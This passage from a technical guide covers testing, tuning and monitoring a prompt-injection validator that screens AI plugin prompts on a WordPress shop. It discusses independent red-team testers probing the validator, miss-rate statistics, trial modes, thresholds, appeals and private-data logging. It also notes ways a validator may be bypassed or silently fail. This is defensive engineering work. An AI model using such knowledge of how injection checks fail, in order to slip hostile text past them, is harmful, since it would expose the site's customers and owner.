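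The owner should let testers who did not build the validator try to get past it, adapting their attempts as they learn what it refuses. They need the same access as an outside plugin author, including the refusal messages. They should work on a copy of the site with invented customers and pursue a harmless goal, such as making the summary mention a made-up brand. The owner should add anything that gets through to the set of cases rerun after every change. Those cases no longer count as held-out, because the developers will have used them to improve the validator.

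### How many tests are enough

Suppose the validator catches all 300 attacks in the held-out set. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

A check with a miss rate well above 1% would be unlikely to pass 300 tests in a row, but one with a miss rate of 0.3% would do so about 41% of the time. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the true miss rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, after *n* independent tests without a miss. For 300 tests, this limit is 1%. The owner would need 3,000 tests without a miss to support a claim of 0.1%. A single miss in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%.

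The tests have to be independent, and reworded attacks often aren't. If the 300 tests are ten attacks in thirty wordings each, and the validator treats all wordings of an attack alike, the owner has only ten independent results and the limit is about 26%. Dividing 300 independent tests equally among six classes leaves 50 for each, so the limit for any single class is about 6%.

The rule also covers only attacks like those in the test. It places no limit on the success of someone who invents a new kind of attack or keeps trying until one works.

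The same arithmetic applies to false blocks. The owner needs 3,000 harmless prompts without a block to support a false block rate of at most 0.1%. A plugin that sends 20 prompts a day would take 150 days to produce that many, so the owner may have to accept a less certain figure.

### A trial period without blocking

Even good tests don't cover everything that happens on a live site, so the validator should first run for a while without blocking anything. *HandL AI Connector Access Control* has a learn mode for this. It records each call that plugins make through the WordPress AI Client and the decision its rules would have produced, but doesn't enforce its deny rules.

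UTM Grabber's *How to Track WordPress AI Token Usage by Plugin*, a guide from the plugin's maker, recommends using the site normally for a representative period and deliberately triggering the known AI features. The site owner then reviews the log, sets rules for each plugin, turns off learn mode and retests every feature that should still work.

HandL's rules mostly concern who may use AI and for what, and don't test text for injections. The shop's validator therefore needs its own mode, similar to learn mode, that records failed tests and scores. Learn mode can run alongside it to show which plugins are active.

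The log holds 200 entries by default and 1,000 at most. On a site with 500 AI calls a day, the default would cover less than ten hours and the maximum two days, so the owner would have to export the log regularly. UTM Grabber's guide, written for an early version, also lists a 240-character limit for the saved prompt preview. The summariser's instruction could fill that space before the first review begins, so the preview is a poor basis for judging whether a block was false.

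The check does not block hostile text during a trial, so the email and refund tools should stay off. Exact rules can start blocking sooner than the classifier, once the owner has corrected any plugins that break them. After the trial, turning on blocking for one plugin at a time is safer.

### Setting thresholds, delay and cost

To choose a threshold, the owner decides what false block rate is tolerable, given that false alarms can outnumber real attacks even at 1%, and finds the score that gives this rate on the harmless prompts from the trial. The owner then measures the miss rate at that score on the held-out set. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a similar evaluation that fixes one threshold at a low false block rate, removes duplicates across datasets, and measures how well the threshold transfers to datasets left out of training.

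Anyone who retrains a classifier or installs a new version has to choose the threshold again, because the best threshold can change. Shire and Kim trained the same classifier five times, changing only the random starting point, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

The delay budget could be less than 300 milliseconds for 95% of prompts. A small classifier could realistically test a review in 15 milliseconds, so testing forty reviews one after another would take 600 milliseconds. The shop could instead test each review when a customer posts it and store the result with a keyed hash of the text. The validator would reuse the result only if the text, the rules and the classifier were unchanged.

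The owner should measure the delay at the busiest time of day, because a validator that fails closed blocks every prompt whose check times out, even if the prompt is harmless.

The shop should also cap its spending on the check, especially if a second language model judges the reviews the classifier flags, because somebody could post thousands of suspicious reviews. Once the shop reaches the cap, it should leave flagged reviews out of the prompt rather than let them through unjudged.

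### Retesting after changes

A validator that passed every test in March may not work in June, even if nobody has touched it.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new or updated plugin | The coverage test and the false block test for that plugin |
| A new model or provider | The coverage test, and the held-out attacks on the validator and model together, since the new model may understand text that the old one didn't |
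| A new rule, threshold or classifier | False blocks for every plugin, and misses on the held-out set |
| An update to the host or the validator | The coverage test, and the test with the classifier switched off |

Software can catch some of these changes. *HandL AI Connector Access Control* lets an owner save sample calls with the decision expected for each. It reruns the calls before applying new rules and warns if a result would change. It also emails the owner when a plugin makes its first AI call, and can send an alert when a plugin uses a new provider or model.

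According to its change log, changes made on the rules screen did not save in versions 1.3.0 to 1.5.0. An owner who set a plugin to "deny" there could have believed for several versions that the rule was in force. The owner should therefore also test on the live site, by triggering the feature after changing a rule and confirming that the result has changed.

It also helps to send two test prompts every hour, one that must pass and one that breaks an exact rule and must fail. If the second one passes, the validator may have stopped loading. HandL's plugin sends an alert when someone deactivates it, and an optional "hardened" mode can keep AI Client calls blocked while it is off.

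AI Puffer's *WordPress AI Connectors* describes an experimental feature of WordPress' AI plugin that can hold requests until an administrator approves the plugin that made them. Approval would be a convenient time to run the coverage test.

### Appeals from plugin authors

An honest plugin author needs a way to challenge a refusal. The author could send the host the reference number from the refusal message and explain what the prompt was for. A person then reads the logged details and corrects the rule, helps the author fix the plugin, or allows a temporary exception.

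An exception should cover one plugin, one field and one test, and it should expire. In a related case, when HandL's plugin blocks an editor's AI request, the editor can ask for access and the site owner can allow it for 24 hours. The owner receives at most one email per plugin per day, so repeated requests can't fill the inbox.

A malicious plugin author can appeal too, so the reply to an appeal, like the refusal message, should leave out classifier scores and the exact passage that raised them. Prompts from successful appeals are useful in the false block test because they are harmless texts that the validator has wrongly blocked.

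### Logs without a second store of private data

If the validator removes a customer's address from a prompt but logs the original, the shop has another copy of the address to protect. With logging on, HandL's plugin can store the start of the prompt, the user's name and the full URL of the request. UTM Grabber warns that URLs can contain names and email addresses, and that logs can be included in database backups and test copies of a site.

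Most log entries can omit the prompt text, because the time, plugin, template, decision, failed rule, score and length are enough for routine monitoring. A keyed hash lets the owner recognise repeated text without storing it. If the hash had no key, anybody could work out a short text, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible number and looking for a match.

To investigate refusals and appeals, the host needs some full prompts. It can remove personal data from them, keep them in a separate store that few people can open, and delete them after perhaps 14 days. The real prompts that the owner collected for the false block test need the same care.

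Uninstalling a logging tool may not delete its log. Since version 1.7.0, HandL's plugin has kept its data by default, and an owner who wants it deleted has to choose that before uninstalling.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A feature answers but leaves no entry in the validator's log | The plugin uses its own key, or an entry point that the check doesn't cover | Revoke the key or block the route, then repeat the coverage test |
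| The usage record contains requests from times when the site was idle | A scheduled job, or somebody has copied the key | Compare the times with the job schedule, and replace the key if nothing matches |
| One plugin has far more false blocks than the others | The classifier is unfamiliar with its subject or format | Register a template for it and choose a threshold from its own harmless prompts |
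| Refusals rise suddenly for every plugin | The classifier is timing out, or somebody has changed a rule or version | Check errors and delay, and restore the last version that passed its tests |
| Refusals fall to zero | The validator isn't loading, fails open, or is still in its trial mode | Send a prompt that an exact rule must refuse, then correct the setting |
| A feature fails, but the validator has no record of a refusal | Another control blocked it, such as a pending approval or a spending limit | Check that control before changing the validator |
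| The log names the wrong plugin | A shared helper or gateway plugin made the call | Attach the provenance label where the text enters the host |
| The same refusal repeats many times within seconds | The plugin keeps retrying a prompt that can never pass | Mark the refusal as permanent and contact the plugin's author |
| The validator passes its tests, but hostile text still gets through | The tests resemble the training data, or the attack is of a new kind | Bring in independent testers and build a new held-out set |
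| Customers' details turn up in the log | The validator logs text before removing personal data, or stores full web addresses | Delete the entries, including copies in backups, and log only the cleaned text |
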